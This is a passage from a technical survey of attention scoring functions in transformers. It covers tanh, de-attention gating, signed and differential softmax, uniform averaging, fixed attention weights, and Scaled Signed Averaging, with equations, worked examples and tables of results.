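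Tanh also makes it harder to exclude irrelevant tokens. Under softmax, sigmoid and ReLU, a very negative score gives a token a weight at or near 0, but under tanh it gives a weight near −1. If one relevant token scores 10 and 999 irrelevant ones score −5, the irrelevant weights add up to about −999. A token needs a score very close to 0 to be ignored. Suppose the 999 scores scatter around 0 with a typical size of 0.1, and the values are independent random numbers of typical size 1. The irrelevant tokens still contribute about 3 to the output, compared with about 1 from the relevant token.

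### Compositional De-Attention

Tay, Luu and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional De-Attention Networks*, deal with this by adding a gate that can push weights to zero. They multiply the tanh of a similarity by the sigmoid of a dissimilarity:

$$a_{ij} = \tanh\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \sigma\left(-\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|_1}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The distance $\|q_i - k_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the query and the key, so it is never negative and the gate can't exceed ½. Tay and colleagues therefore either double the gate or shift the distances to average zero. The head can then add a token (a weight near 1), subtract it (near −1) or delete it (near 0).

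The gate also weakens subtraction by shrinking negative weights. For vectors of a given length, a negative dot product means that the query and key point in different directions and are therefore far apart. The four example tokens from the first section have tanh weights of 0.964, 0.762, 0 and −0.762. The doubled gate changes these to 0.964, 0.410, 0 and −0.072, which nearly eliminates the negative weight.

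Tay and colleagues replaced the attention in existing models with this method and tested them on six kinds of language task. This table shows one or two results for each kind.

| Task | Dataset | Measure | Standard attention | De-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Quasar-T | Exact matches | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Question answering | SearchQA | Exact matches | 56.8% | 57.2% |
| Ranking answers | WikiQA | Mean average precision | 66.4 | 70.5 |
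| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | SNLI | Accuracy | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| English-to-Vietnamese translation | IWSLT'15 | BLEU | 28.4 | 29.8 |
| Sentiment analysis | SST | Accuracy | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Writing code from a description | AlgoLisp | Accuracy | 96.8% | 97.7% |

They also report 84.3% on a set of arithmetic problems against 76.1% for a transformer, but they took the transformer's figure from another paper.

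Negative weights may have had little to do with these gains. When Tay and colleagues replaced the tanh with a second sigmoid, which makes every weight positive, the translation score on development data fell only from 27.8 to 27.5 BLEU. Replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh lowered the score much further, to 23.1. Subtracting the mean from the scores to balance positive and negative values lowered it to 26.9. In the trained model, most tanh values were close to 0 and tended to be slightly negative, although they had been saturated early in training.

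NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, published the reviews. One reviewer worried that the paper offered several versions of the formula without stating which experiment used which, since a method that needs a different version for each dataset is less general. Others wanted more datasets per task and an explanation of why so many weights were near zero. One also noticed that the final weights looked much like the tanh values alone and asked whether the gate mattered. The published paper includes the comparison of different functions and two datasets that a reviewer had asked for, SNLI and SST, but it still has no result for tanh without a gate.

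### Why tanh may be slow to start learning

Duranthon and colleagues prove a result that suggests another weakness of plain tanh. In their task, the answer depends on one token at a random position. The head has to learn a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. A token's dot product with $k$ gives its score, and its dot product with $v$ gives its value. Let $m_k$ and $m_v$ measure how well $k$ and $v$ line up with the right directions. When training starts from random vectors with many dimensions, both measures are close to zero.

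For a pointwise scoring function $h$, the expected squared error is

$$1 - 2\, m_v\, \mathbb{E}[h(s_*)] + q_v\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l h(s_l)^2\Big]$$

where $s_*$ is the relevant token's score and $q_v$ is the average squared entry of $v$. The middle term is the only one that rewards a better $v$, and it does so in proportion to the average weight on the relevant token. At the start, that token's score is as likely to be positive as negative. Tanh is an odd function, meaning that $\tanh(-s) = -\tanh(s)$, so the average weight is zero and improving $v$ slightly doesn't lower the error.

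Improving $k$ slightly doesn't help either. Its effect on the middle term is multiplied by $m_v$, which is zero. The last term contains squared weights, which are the same for $s$ and $-s$, so a small shift in the scores doesn't change its average to first order. Both gradients are therefore zero.

Duranthon and colleagues name two functions with this problem, the unchanged score and erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. The proof relies only on the function being odd, so it also covers tanh. Models that use these functions can still learn, but they start more slowly and need more training steps and data. Random vectors are never exactly unaligned, so in practice the gradients are small instead of zero.

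Adding a constant $c$ to the function fixes this, because the relevant token then has an average weight of $c$ at the start. Duranthon and colleagues add 1 to erf. For tanh, adding 1 gives $1 + \tanh(s) = 2\sigma(2s)$, which is sigmoid scoring again and allows no negative weights. A constant of 0.1 would also make the gradient nonzero and would still allow weights down to −0.9, but the initial gradient would be ten times smaller than with a constant of 1.

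The gate in Compositional De-Attention has a similar effect. Reversing a key flips the sign of the tanh factor but also changes the key's distance from the query. In the four-token example, reversing the first token's key changes its weight from 0.964 to −0.035, not −0.964. Matching keys therefore get larger weights, in absolute value, than opposite keys, and the weights no longer average zero.

There is almost no direct evidence on how plain tanh scoring performs in a language model. Tay and colleagues always paired tanh with a gate, and they trained their models to translate, classify or answer questions rather than to predict general text. Researchers have tried tanh heads in small in-context learning models, but mixed with other kinds of head. The larger experiments with negative weights all keep some form of softmax.

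### Negative weights from a single softmax

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, apply softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restore the signs:

$$a_{ij} = \text{sign}(s_{ij})\, \frac{e^{|s_{ij}|}}{\sum_l e^{|s_{il}|}}$$

They call this Cog Attention. Under softmax, a head's value and output matrices determine what it does with a token's content, and these matrices are the same for every input. A head whose matrices copy content can't also delete it. With signed weights, one head can copy one token, delete another and leave a third almost untouched, depending on the scores. Lv and colleagues kept the exponential because the weights were too flat without it.

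Keeping the exponential also keeps both of softmax's failures. The sizes of the weights are an ordinary softmax of $|s|$, so they disperse on long inputs when the scores are bounded. A single large positive score still saturates the head, and now a large negative score does too. If one token scores −10 and 39 others score 0.1, the first gets a weight of −0.998. The function also jumps at zero. In the four-token example, the third token's weight changes from −0.072 to 0.072 when its score moves from just below 0 to just above it.

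Zheng and colleagues designed Self-Adjust Softmax to reduce vanishing gradients, and negative weights were a side effect. They multiply each softmax weight by its score:

$$b_{ij} = s_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial b_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij} + s_{ij}\, a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij})$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight. As $a_{ij}$ approaches 1, its derivative vanishes, but the derivative of $b_{ij}$ approaches 1. With scores of 10, 5, 0 and −5, the first token's derivative is 0.0067 for $a_{ij}$ and 1.06 for $b_{ij}$. This mostly lets the head change how strongly it passes on the highest-scoring token. Tokens with almost no softmax weight still have small derivatives, so the head remains slow to shift its attention to them. $b_{ij}$ also has no upper limit, so a token with a softmax weight near 1 and a score of 70 gets a weight of about 70.

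The negative weights are small because the exponential shrinks them. The product $s\,e^{s}$ is lowest at a score of −1 and rises towards zero as the score falls further, so a token with a very negative score gets almost no weight, as under softmax. The table applies these methods to the four example tokens, which have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Scoring function | Weights of the four tokens | Output |
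|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.964, 0.762, 0, −0.762 | −5.6 |
| Compositional De-Attention, doubled gate | 0.964, 0.410, 0, −0.072 | 14.9 |
| Cog Attention | 0.534, 0.197, 0, −0.197 | 1.4 |
| Score times softmax | 1.288, 0.237, 0, −0.032 | 16.3 |

Zheng and colleagues' preferred version avoids negative weights. It shifts and rescales the multiplying score so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$b_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \min(s_{\min}, 0)}{\max(s_{\max}, 0) - \min(s_{\min}, 0)}\; a_{ij}$$

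In a model with 2.7 billion parameters and rotary position encoding, this lowered perplexity on books from 29.98 to 29.15. In smaller models, the signed version was sometimes better. With 128-token inputs and rotary encoding, perplexity was 89.60 for softmax, 85.98 for the signed version and 89.36 for the preferred version. With 1,024-token inputs, the signed version was slightly worse than softmax (28.96 against 28.78). These runs show that a transformer can train with negative weights, but they provide little evidence that negative weights help.

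### Subtracting one softmax from another

The most extensively tested route to negative weights comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024). Each head has two sets of queries and keys, computes a softmax for each, and subtracts one from the other:

$$a_{ij} = a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}$$

The model learns $\lambda$, which starts at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in deep layers. If both softmaxes spread similar weight over irrelevant tokens, the subtraction removes most of it. For example, suppose the first softmax gives a relevant token 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each, while the second gives the relevant token 0.02 and the others 0.14 each. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the subtraction leaves the relevant token with 0.286 and each of the others with 0.002, so the relevant token's share of the total rises from 30% to 95%. The weights now sum to only 0.3, but the layer then rescales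 each head's output to a standard size.

This could offset dispersion, because the small weights on irrelevant tokens, which add up over long inputs, would largely cancel. It depends on the model learning two softmaxes that give similar weights to the irrelevant tokens but different weights to the relevant one.

The paper compares models with 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters. According to curves fitted to the results, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matched the loss of an ordinary transformer with 11 billion. A differential model with 3 billion parameters needed 160 billion training tokens to match a transformer trained on 251 billion. In a test that asked for two of the six city-and-number pairs in a 4,000-token text, accuracy was 85% with differential attention and 55% with softmax.

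Researchers disagree about the reason for these gains. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own differential model and examined its weights. The two softmaxes agreed more on unimportant tokens than on important ones, as the noise-cancelling account predicts. But outside the lowest layers, fewer of the final weights were near zero than with softmax, and many were clearly negative. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model uses negative weights to mark tokens as counting against an answer. In a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other, the head can subtract the giver when predicting the receiver's name. They also found that heads duplicated each other less and that training was less stable with a fixed $\lambda$. *NDT* (2026) rejects the noise-cancelling account more fully. It attributes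 the gains to the two softmaxes specialising in different aspects of the text, and proposes adding them instead of subtracting.

Kong and colleagues also built a version for models that have already been trained. It leaves the softmax weights unchanged and subtracts a learned transformation of each chosen head's output. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on eleven tests from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best ordinary fine-tuning method reached 61.9. About nine tenths of the improvement came from two of the tests, so it may not be general.

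*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) revises the differential design to speed up text generation and make training large models more stable. It doubles the queries but not the keys and values, which lets it generate text as fast as an ordinary transformer. Its code computes $\lambda$ separately for each token and head and passes it through a sigmoid, so the model can weaken the subtraction where it isn't useful.

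Other recent designs allow negative weights in different kinds of attention. Softmax gives each of $t$ tokens an equal share of $1/t$ plus a deviation, and the deviations sum to zero. *ZeroS*, a linear-attention method by Lu, Han and colleagues, removes the equal share because it dilutes attention on long inputs, and reweights the deviations, some of which are negative. Huang (2026) sets weights below a length-dependent threshold to zero and then subtracts a second set of weights. More than 99% of the final weights are exactly zero.

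*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) compared Cog Attention and differential attention under the same training conditions. Its own method computes several scores for each pair of tokens and averages them before applying softmax, so its weights are never negative. With 125 million parameters, average accuracy on eight tests was 39.8% for softmax, 40.3% for Cog Attention, 40.5% for differential attention and 41.2% for the averaging method. At that size, all three alternatives did slightly better when the lower half of the layers kept ordinary softmax. With 1.2 billion parameters, average accuracy was 47.2% for softmax, 47.6% for differential attention and 48.9% for the averaging method.

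Kobyzev and colleagues found much smaller gains from negative weights than the savings reported in *Differential Transformer*, although they were promoting a rival method and used smaller models. They also found that 50% of Cog Attention's weights on the first token were negative, as were 41% of differential attention's. Softmax models often use that token as an attention sink, and Kobyzev and colleagues argue that giving it negative weights can discard information the model needs.

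## Uniform averaging: giving every token the same weight

Uniform averaging ignores the scores and gives each of the $L$ tokens the same weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}, \qquad o_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j v_j$$

Softmax also gives every token the same weight when the query and key matrices contain only zeros, because every score is then 0. It approaches uniform weights at very high temperatures, or when bounded scores cause its weights to disperse over a long input. In a model that generates text from left to right, token $i$ averages over the first $i$ tokens, each with a weight of $1/i$.

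An averaging head can't saturate, because its weights don't depend on the scores. In the earlier prompt with one 70 among 39 ones, the 70 gets a weight of 1/40, or 2.5%. It still supplies 70/109 of the output, or 64%, because its value vector is 70 times as long as that of a 1.

An averaging head can't select relevant tokens either. If one token among 1,000 is relevant, changing its value moves the output by only a thousandth as much. The query has no effect, so without a mask every token receives the same output.

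### What an average can compute

The average of ones and zeros is the proportion of ones. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0, and the head gives each 1 the value $(1, 0)$ and each 0 the value $(0, 1)$. The output is $(0.6, 0.4)$. The first entry is larger, so most symbols are ones. Merrill and colleagues use this construction to prove that a single averaging head can solve the majority task, which asks whether a string has more ones than zeros.

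The difference between the two entries can get very small on long inputs. If a string of 1,000,001 symbols has one more 1 than 0, the difference is about a millionth. Merrill and colleagues pass the entries through layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In exact arithmetic, this turns the pair $(0.000001, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$. Real software adds a small constant to the divisor, which weakens the effect when the difference is this small.

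To get a count, the model also needs the number of tokens. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) show in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* how averaging can supply it. A first head averages the alternating values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on over the tokens up to each position. The result is 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 everywhere else, so a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) can mark the first token with a 1 and the rest with a 0. A second head averages these marks, which gives $1/i$ at position $i$. In the example, the proportion of ones is 0.6 and $1/i$ is 0.2, so there are three ones. The model can check for at least three ones without dividing, by testing whether $0.6 - 3 \times 0.2$ is at least zero.

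Two layers of averaging can check whether brackets balance. The first gives each opening bracket the value 1 and each closing bracket the value −1, and averages the values up to each position. For the string "())(", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The final 0 means the string has equally many brackets of each kind, but the negative average at the third position means that a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. A feed-forward layer marks every position with a negative average, and a second averaging head computes the share of marked positions, which is a quarter here. That share must be zero for a string to balance, so this string does not.

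Every token matters equally in these tasks, so they need no selection, and selection alone can't solve some of them. A head with "hard attention" gives all its weight to a single top-scoring token. Earlier work proved that small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can simulate models built from such heads. No circuit of that kind can solve majority, so these models can't either. Saturated attention splits its weight equally among the tokens tied for the highest score, so it averages uniformly when all tokens tie. Merrill and colleagues prove that circuits can simulate it too if they also have threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) strengthens this result by showing that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths.

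Ordinary transformers can learn majority. Merrill and colleagues trained one-layer models on strings with an average length of 50 and tested them on strings averaging up to 250. Models without position information generalised best, as expected, since order doesn't affect the majority. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained softmax models on strings of up to 32 symbols, and some still solved majority at 256.

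However, training does not always find a solution that averaging allows. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 designs on brackets nested to any depth, and only one worked up to 256 symbols, in only one of five training runs. Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, was harder still. It also depends on every token, but each additional 1 flips the answer, so strings with nearly identical proportions of 1s can need opposite answers. With strings of eight symbols and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on a sample of the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%.

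Some models learn to average without being constrained to. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes a transformer trained on transitive inference, working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. Its attention weights were almost exactly uniform across 1,000 examples.

### Why averaging is bad at lookups

Altabaa and colleagues prove how much larger a model must be to look up a value by averaging. In their task, the input lists $L = 2^m$ keys, each with a value of 1 or −1, and ends with a query naming the key whose value the model must return. One softmax head can do this with token vectors of only $m + 2$ entries.

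An averaging head outputs the sum of the tokens' value vectors divided by the number of tokens. The query comes last, so it can't change what the earlier tokens contribute to that sum. The sums must therefore encode every key's value in the list. If two lists gave the same sums but differed in one key's value, the model would return the same answer for that key in both cases and get one of them wrong.

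There are $2^L$ possible lists of values. If every number in the model has $p$ bits, each entry of a sum can take at most $2^{p+m}$ different values. With $V$ entries across all heads and layers, the model can tell apart at most $2^{V(p+m)}$ lists, so

$$V \geq \frac{L}{p + m}$$

With about a million keys ($m = 20$), 16-bit numbers and four layers, uniform averaging needs at least 7,282 value entries per layer on average, whereas the softmax head needs vectors of 22 entries. The fixed-size state of linear attention has a similar limit. Altabaa and colleagues also found this gap between softmax and uniform averaging when they trained both kinds of model on such lookups.

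Averaging also fails at a simpler lookup that language models often use, finding the last occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol after it. Altabaa and colleagues prove that no fixed-size program can do this for inputs of every length if it moves information between positions only by counting. Small softmax transformers learned the task, and some designs still solved it on inputs eight times longer than those in training.

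### Averaging and fixed weights in translation

Zhang, Xiong and Su (2018), in *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network*, used averaging to make translation faster. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The decoder uses self-attention to look at the words it has already written and cross-attention to look at the source. Zhang and colleagues replaced only the decoder's self-attention, computing for each position $j$

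$$g_j = \text{FFN}\left(\frac{1}{j}\sum_{k=1}^{j} y_k\right)$$

where $y_k$ is the vector of the $k$th word and FFN is a feed-forward network. A gate then mixes $g_j$ with the current word's vector $y_j$. The decoder can keep a running total instead of comparing each new word with all the earlier ones.

On English-to-German translation, this Average Attention Network scored 26.31 BLEU, against 26.37 for the transformer. Removing the feed-forward network lowered the score to 26.05, and removing the gate instead lowered it to 25.91. In twelve further tests, covering six language pairs in both directions, it scored an average of 0.20 points below the transformer. It scored slightly higher than the transformer from German to English, and its largest loss was 0.52 points from English to Turkish, the pair with the least training data. It translated between 3.7 and 7 times as fast as the transformer.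 *Marian* (2018), a translation system built for speed, adopted the method with a smaller feed-forward network.

The decoder still used ordinary softmax cross-attention for the hardest selection, which is finding the part of the English sentence it needs to choose the next German word. The encoder also kept its softmax heads. The gate and the residual connection carried the current word to the next layer, so the average only had to summarise the words written so far.

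You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, tested removing the softmax from cross-attention too. Their fixed weights depend on position, not content, and are far from uniform. In each self-attention head, the weights follow a bell curve centred on the current word or a neighbouring one, with values of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. For cross-attention, they centred the curves on the corresponding position in the source sentence, adjusted for the average difference in length between the languages. The table gives BLEU scores.

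| Translation task | All attention learned | Fixed self-attention | Fixed self- and cross-attention | Fixed, with one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English to Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English to German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

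Using fixed weights in self-attention lowered scores only slightly, but using them in cross-attention as well lowered scores by 4.7 to 8.9 points on these tasks. A single learned head in the decoder's last layer recovered much of the loss, especially on the smaller datasets.

Self-attention with fixed weights was still useful. Removing it lowered the English-to-Romanian score by almost six points, to 27.0. The model needed information from nearby words, but it hardly mattered whether the weights depended on what those words were. Uniform weights would have blurred this local information, and You et al. found in preliminary tests that using them in the encoder lowered BLEU.

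The feed-forward layers made up for part of the missing flexibility. In a four-layer English-to-Romanian model, removing them lowered BLEU by 1.8 points with learned self-attention and 3.2 with fixed self-attention. BLEU also doesn't capture some errors. Models with fixed weights fell further behind at matching verbs to their subjects as the distance between the two words grew.

### Pooling in vision

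*MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) replaced attention in an image classifier with pooling, which averages each image patch with its neighbours. The resulting model, PoolFormer, was consistently more accurate on ImageNet than DeiT, a well-tuned vision transformer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the general architecture matters more than the method of mixing tokens.

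*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) went further and replaced the mixing step with an identity function, which moves nothing between patches, in one model and with random mixing in another. Both models still performed solidly. This supports the claim about the architecture, but it also means image classification is a weak test of a scoring function. These networks merge neighbouring patches as they reduce the image's resolution, so even the identity version can combine local information. Classifying an image also rarely depends on finding one particular patch among thousands.

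### Replacing attention in trained language models

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, asked how much trained models rely on attention weights that change with the input. In six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, they replaced each head's weights with that head's average weights over many texts, so that the head applied the same weights to every input. They froze the models' other parameters and trained only a small classifier on top for each task.

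Replacing every head lowered performance by 8% on average, but replacing only the half that depended least on the input, according to a learned measure, made almost no difference. Models that performed better before the replacement lost more. The averaged weights were again far from uniform, since in about 90% of heads each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours.

Hassid and colleagues also set all the attention weights to zero, which shows how well a model performs when no information moves between tokens. The last column of the table uses that result as a baseline and gives the share of attention's benefit that constant weights preserved in the smaller RoBERTa model.

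| Task | Original | Constant weights | Zero weights | Benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

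The average drop of 8% looks small partly because several tasks need little attention. Constant weights preserved the least performance on the two tasks that compare a pair of sentences, where the model must match words whose positions vary between inputs. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found a similar divide in other models. Shuffling the attention weights left most predictions correct when the input was a single text, but not when the model had to relate two texts.

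Performance also fell more on predicting missing words, the task on which most of these models were originally trained, than on the classification tasks. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models were too specialised in this task to adapt, rather than that the task depends more on attention.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, applied the idea to models that generate text. Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, they fixed the heads whose weights varied least between inputs. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised the final perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing half raised it by 2.49%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%.

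The chosen heads were closer to uniform averaging than those in the earlier experiments. They spread their weight more evenly than other heads in the same layers and put 19% of it on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. When a quarter of the heads were chosen, picking them at random instead nearly doubled the increase in perplexity.

The rest of the network needed further training to adapt to the fixed heads. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads after training, perplexity rose by 8.2%, about ten times as much as when they fixed them halfway through.

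Fixed heads even seemed to help with lookups. Li and colleagues trained the small models further to recall values from lists of eight key-value pairs, then tested them on lists of 64 pairs in inputs of the same length. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed got 54.4% right, while models with ordinary attention or with heads removed got between 26.2% and 29.0%. But the other three quarters of its heads used softmax, so they could still match each query to its key. The same applies to a small in-context learning model that combines softmax with averaging, in which half of the heads use softmax.

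## Normalised alternatives that grow more slowly or cut weights to zero

A less drastic option than uniform averaging is to keep softmax's normalisation but replace the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. The weights are still positive and sum to one, but they rise more slowly with the score. This limits the effect of an outlier score but makes it harder to pick out one relevant token among many. Sparsemax and entmax instead cut the weights of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero, so a small lead in score is enough to focus attention, but also to saturate the weights.

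### Scaled Signed Averaging

Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), which Naim, Bhar and Asher (2025) propose in *Scaled Signed Averaging Improves In-Context and Early Learning Benchmark Performance*, replaces the exponential with a power function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{f(s_{ij})}{\sum_l f(s_{il})}, \qquad f(s) = (1 + b|s|)^{\text{sgn}(s)\, p}$$

The model learns $b > 0$ and $p \geq 1$ in training. The sign function $\text{sgn}(s)$ is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones, so $f(s)$ is $(1 + bs)^p$ when $s$ is positive and $1/(1 + b|s|)^p$ when $s$ is negative. The weights are never negative, despite the word "signed" in the name. Very negative scores give weights close to zero, so masking later tokens with a score of minus infinity still works.

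For small scores, SSA can give weights very close to those of softmax. With $b = 1$ and $p = 2$, the four example tokens, which score 2, 1, 0 and −1, get 9, 4, 1 and 0.25 before normalisation. Their weights are 0.632, 0.281, 0.070 and 0.018, compared with 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 under softmax.

The two parameters let SSA range from linear to exponential growth. With $b = p = 1$, the function is $1 + s$ for positive scores. Setting $b = 1/m$ and $p = m$ gives $(1 + s/m)^m$, which approaches $e^s$ as $m$ increases. At a score of 5, SSA gives 57.7 for $m = 10$ and 131.5 for $m = 100$, compared with 148.4 for the exponential.

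In Naim and colleagues' in-context learning models, each head learns its own $b$ and $p$, so some heads can weight tokens more steeply than others. This adds only 192 parameters to a model with 12 layers of 8 heads. Their language model instead fixes $b$ at 0.8 and uses one exponent per layer.

### Two theorems about large scores

The first theorem concerns multiplying all the scores by a constant $\lambda$. For positive scores and a large $\lambda$, the 1 in $(1 + b\lambda s)^p$ hardly matters, so the function is close to $(b\lambda)^p s^p$. The factor $(b\lambda)^p$ is the same for every token and cancels in the division, leaving

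$$a_i \to \frac{s_i^p}{\sum_l s_l^p}$$

Under softmax, the same multiplication drives the top token's weight to one. The table shows softmax and SSA for scores of 3, 2 and 1, with $b = 1$ and $p = 2$ for SSA.

| Scores | Softmax weights | SSA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.552, 0.310, 0.138 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | 0.631, 0.290, 0.079 |
| Limit | 1, 0, 0 | 0.643, 0.286, 0.071 |

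This matters for the number tasks, where the embedding is a learned vector times the number. Multiplying every number in a prompt by 10 makes the queries and keys in the first layer 10 times longer, which multiplies their scores by 100 if we ignore position. Under SSA, tokens with positive scores would still share the weight, but tokens with negative scores would lose nearly all of theirs, because their values of $f$ shrink while the others grow.

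The second theorem covers a single score that pulls ahead while the others stay fixed. If the other tokens' values of $f$ add up to $C$, the share of the weight left for them is

$$1 - a_{\text{top}} = \frac{C}{C + (1 + b\,s_{\text{top}})^p}$$

The other tokens' share of the weight still falls to zero as the top score grows, but only as an inverse power of that score. With $p = 2$, doubling an already large top score cuts their share to about a quarter. Under softmax, adding just 1.4 to the top score has the same effect.

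SSA still saturates, but at higher scores than softmax. In the earlier prompt with one 70 among 39 ones, the 70 scores 7 and each 1 scores 0.1. SSA with $b = 1$ and $p = 2$ gives the 70 a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.96 under softmax. If the outlier is 700 instead, its score is 70 and its SSA weight is 0.99.

Training can still correct a saturated SSA head, however. For any smooth positive function $f$ followed by normalisation, the derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own score is

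$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{f'(s_i)}{f(s_i)}\, a_i (1 - a_i)$$

The ratio $f'/f$ is 1 for the exponential and $pb/(1 + b|s|)$ for SSA. In the prompt with the 70, the derivative for a single 1 is 0.020 under SSA and 0.001 under softmax. In the prompt with the 700, it is 0.0004 under SSA and about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ under softmax.

### What it costs to focus

Suppose one relevant token must get 95% of the weight among 999 others that score 0. Its $f$ has to be 19 times the sum of theirs, or 18,981. Softmax reaches this at a score of about 9.9, while SSA with $b = 1$ and $p = 2$ needs about 137. The table shows how the required score depends on the exponent, with $b = 1$. The last column gives the weight of the 70 in the prompt with 39 ones.

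| Function | Score needed among 999 tokens at 0 | Score needed among 999,999 tokens at 0 | Weight of the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 9.9 | 16.8 | 0.96 |
| SSA, $p = 1$ | 18,980 | 19 million | 0.16 |
| SSA, $p = 2$ | 137 | 4,358 | 0.58 |
| SSA, $p = 3$ | 26 | 266 | 0.91 |
| SSA, $p = 4$ | 10.7 | 65 | 0.99 |

Training can make up the difference by raising $p$. With $b = 1$ and $p = 4$, SSA needs almost the same score as softmax to focus among 1,000 tokens, but it gives the outlier slightly more weight. This is because it grows faster than the exponential up to a score of 3 and more slowly above it. The exponent is also fixed after training, and training on short inputs does little to make it large enough for long ones.

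Larger query and key matrices can also compensate. Raising the score from 9.9 to 137 multiplies it by about 14, which requires each matrix to be about 3.7 times as large. However, a score of 137 is above the limits that QK clip typically enforces. Learning would also be slow at that score. At a weight of 0.95, the derivative of the weight with respect to its score is 0.0475 for softmax but 0.0007 for SSA with $p = 2$, because the ratio $f'/f$ is $2/138$.

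Larger matrices alone can't help much if the irrelevant tokens have positive scores. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 and the other 999 score 1. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.89, and SSA with $p = 2$ gives it 0.03. By the first theorem, multiplying all the scores can raise the SSA weight to at most $100/(100 + 999)$, or 0.09. A higher exponent raises this limit, to 0.91 for $p = 4$.

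The simplest remedy is for the head to learn negative scores for irrelevant tokens. With $b = 1$ and $p = 2$, scores of 10.7 for the relevant token and −10.7 for the others are enough to give the relevant token a weight of 0.95. This gap of 21.4 is still twice what softmax needs, but far smaller than 137. However, the head then has to learn the right level for the scores as well as the gap between them, as with sigmoid scoring.

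A function that levels off can still put most of the weight on one token if the other tokens have negative scores. The function $1 + \tanh(s)$ never exceeds 2, so after normalisation a token can get at most 0.2% of the weight among 999 tokens that score 0. If the others score −5 and the relevant token scores 5, it gets 96%. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) tested this function and others in a two-head attention model that learned to fit linear rules from examples. All the functions were normalised and close to $1 + Cs$ near zero, for some positive constant $C$. The trained models had the same patterns in their weight matrices as a softmax model, and their prediction errors were close to its errors. Performance on this kind of task apparently doesn't depend on how fast the function grows at large scores, but the task also doesn't require finding one token among a thousand.

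No exponent gives both protection from outliers and focus on relevant tokens, because a scoring function receives only the scores. It treats a relevant token that scores 10 the same as an irrelevant outlier that scores 10, so any function steep enough to make the relevant token stand out from a long input also lets the outlier dominate. A replacement for the exponential can help only when outliers score higher than relevant tokens usually do, by being steep over the usual range and flatter above it. SSA has roughly this shape, since its ratio $f'/f$ is highest at a score of zero and falls as the score moves away from zero.

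### Plain powers of the score

The 1 in SSA's formula matters more than it might seem. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, leave it out and normalise an even power of the score:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^p}{\sum_l s_{il}^p}$$

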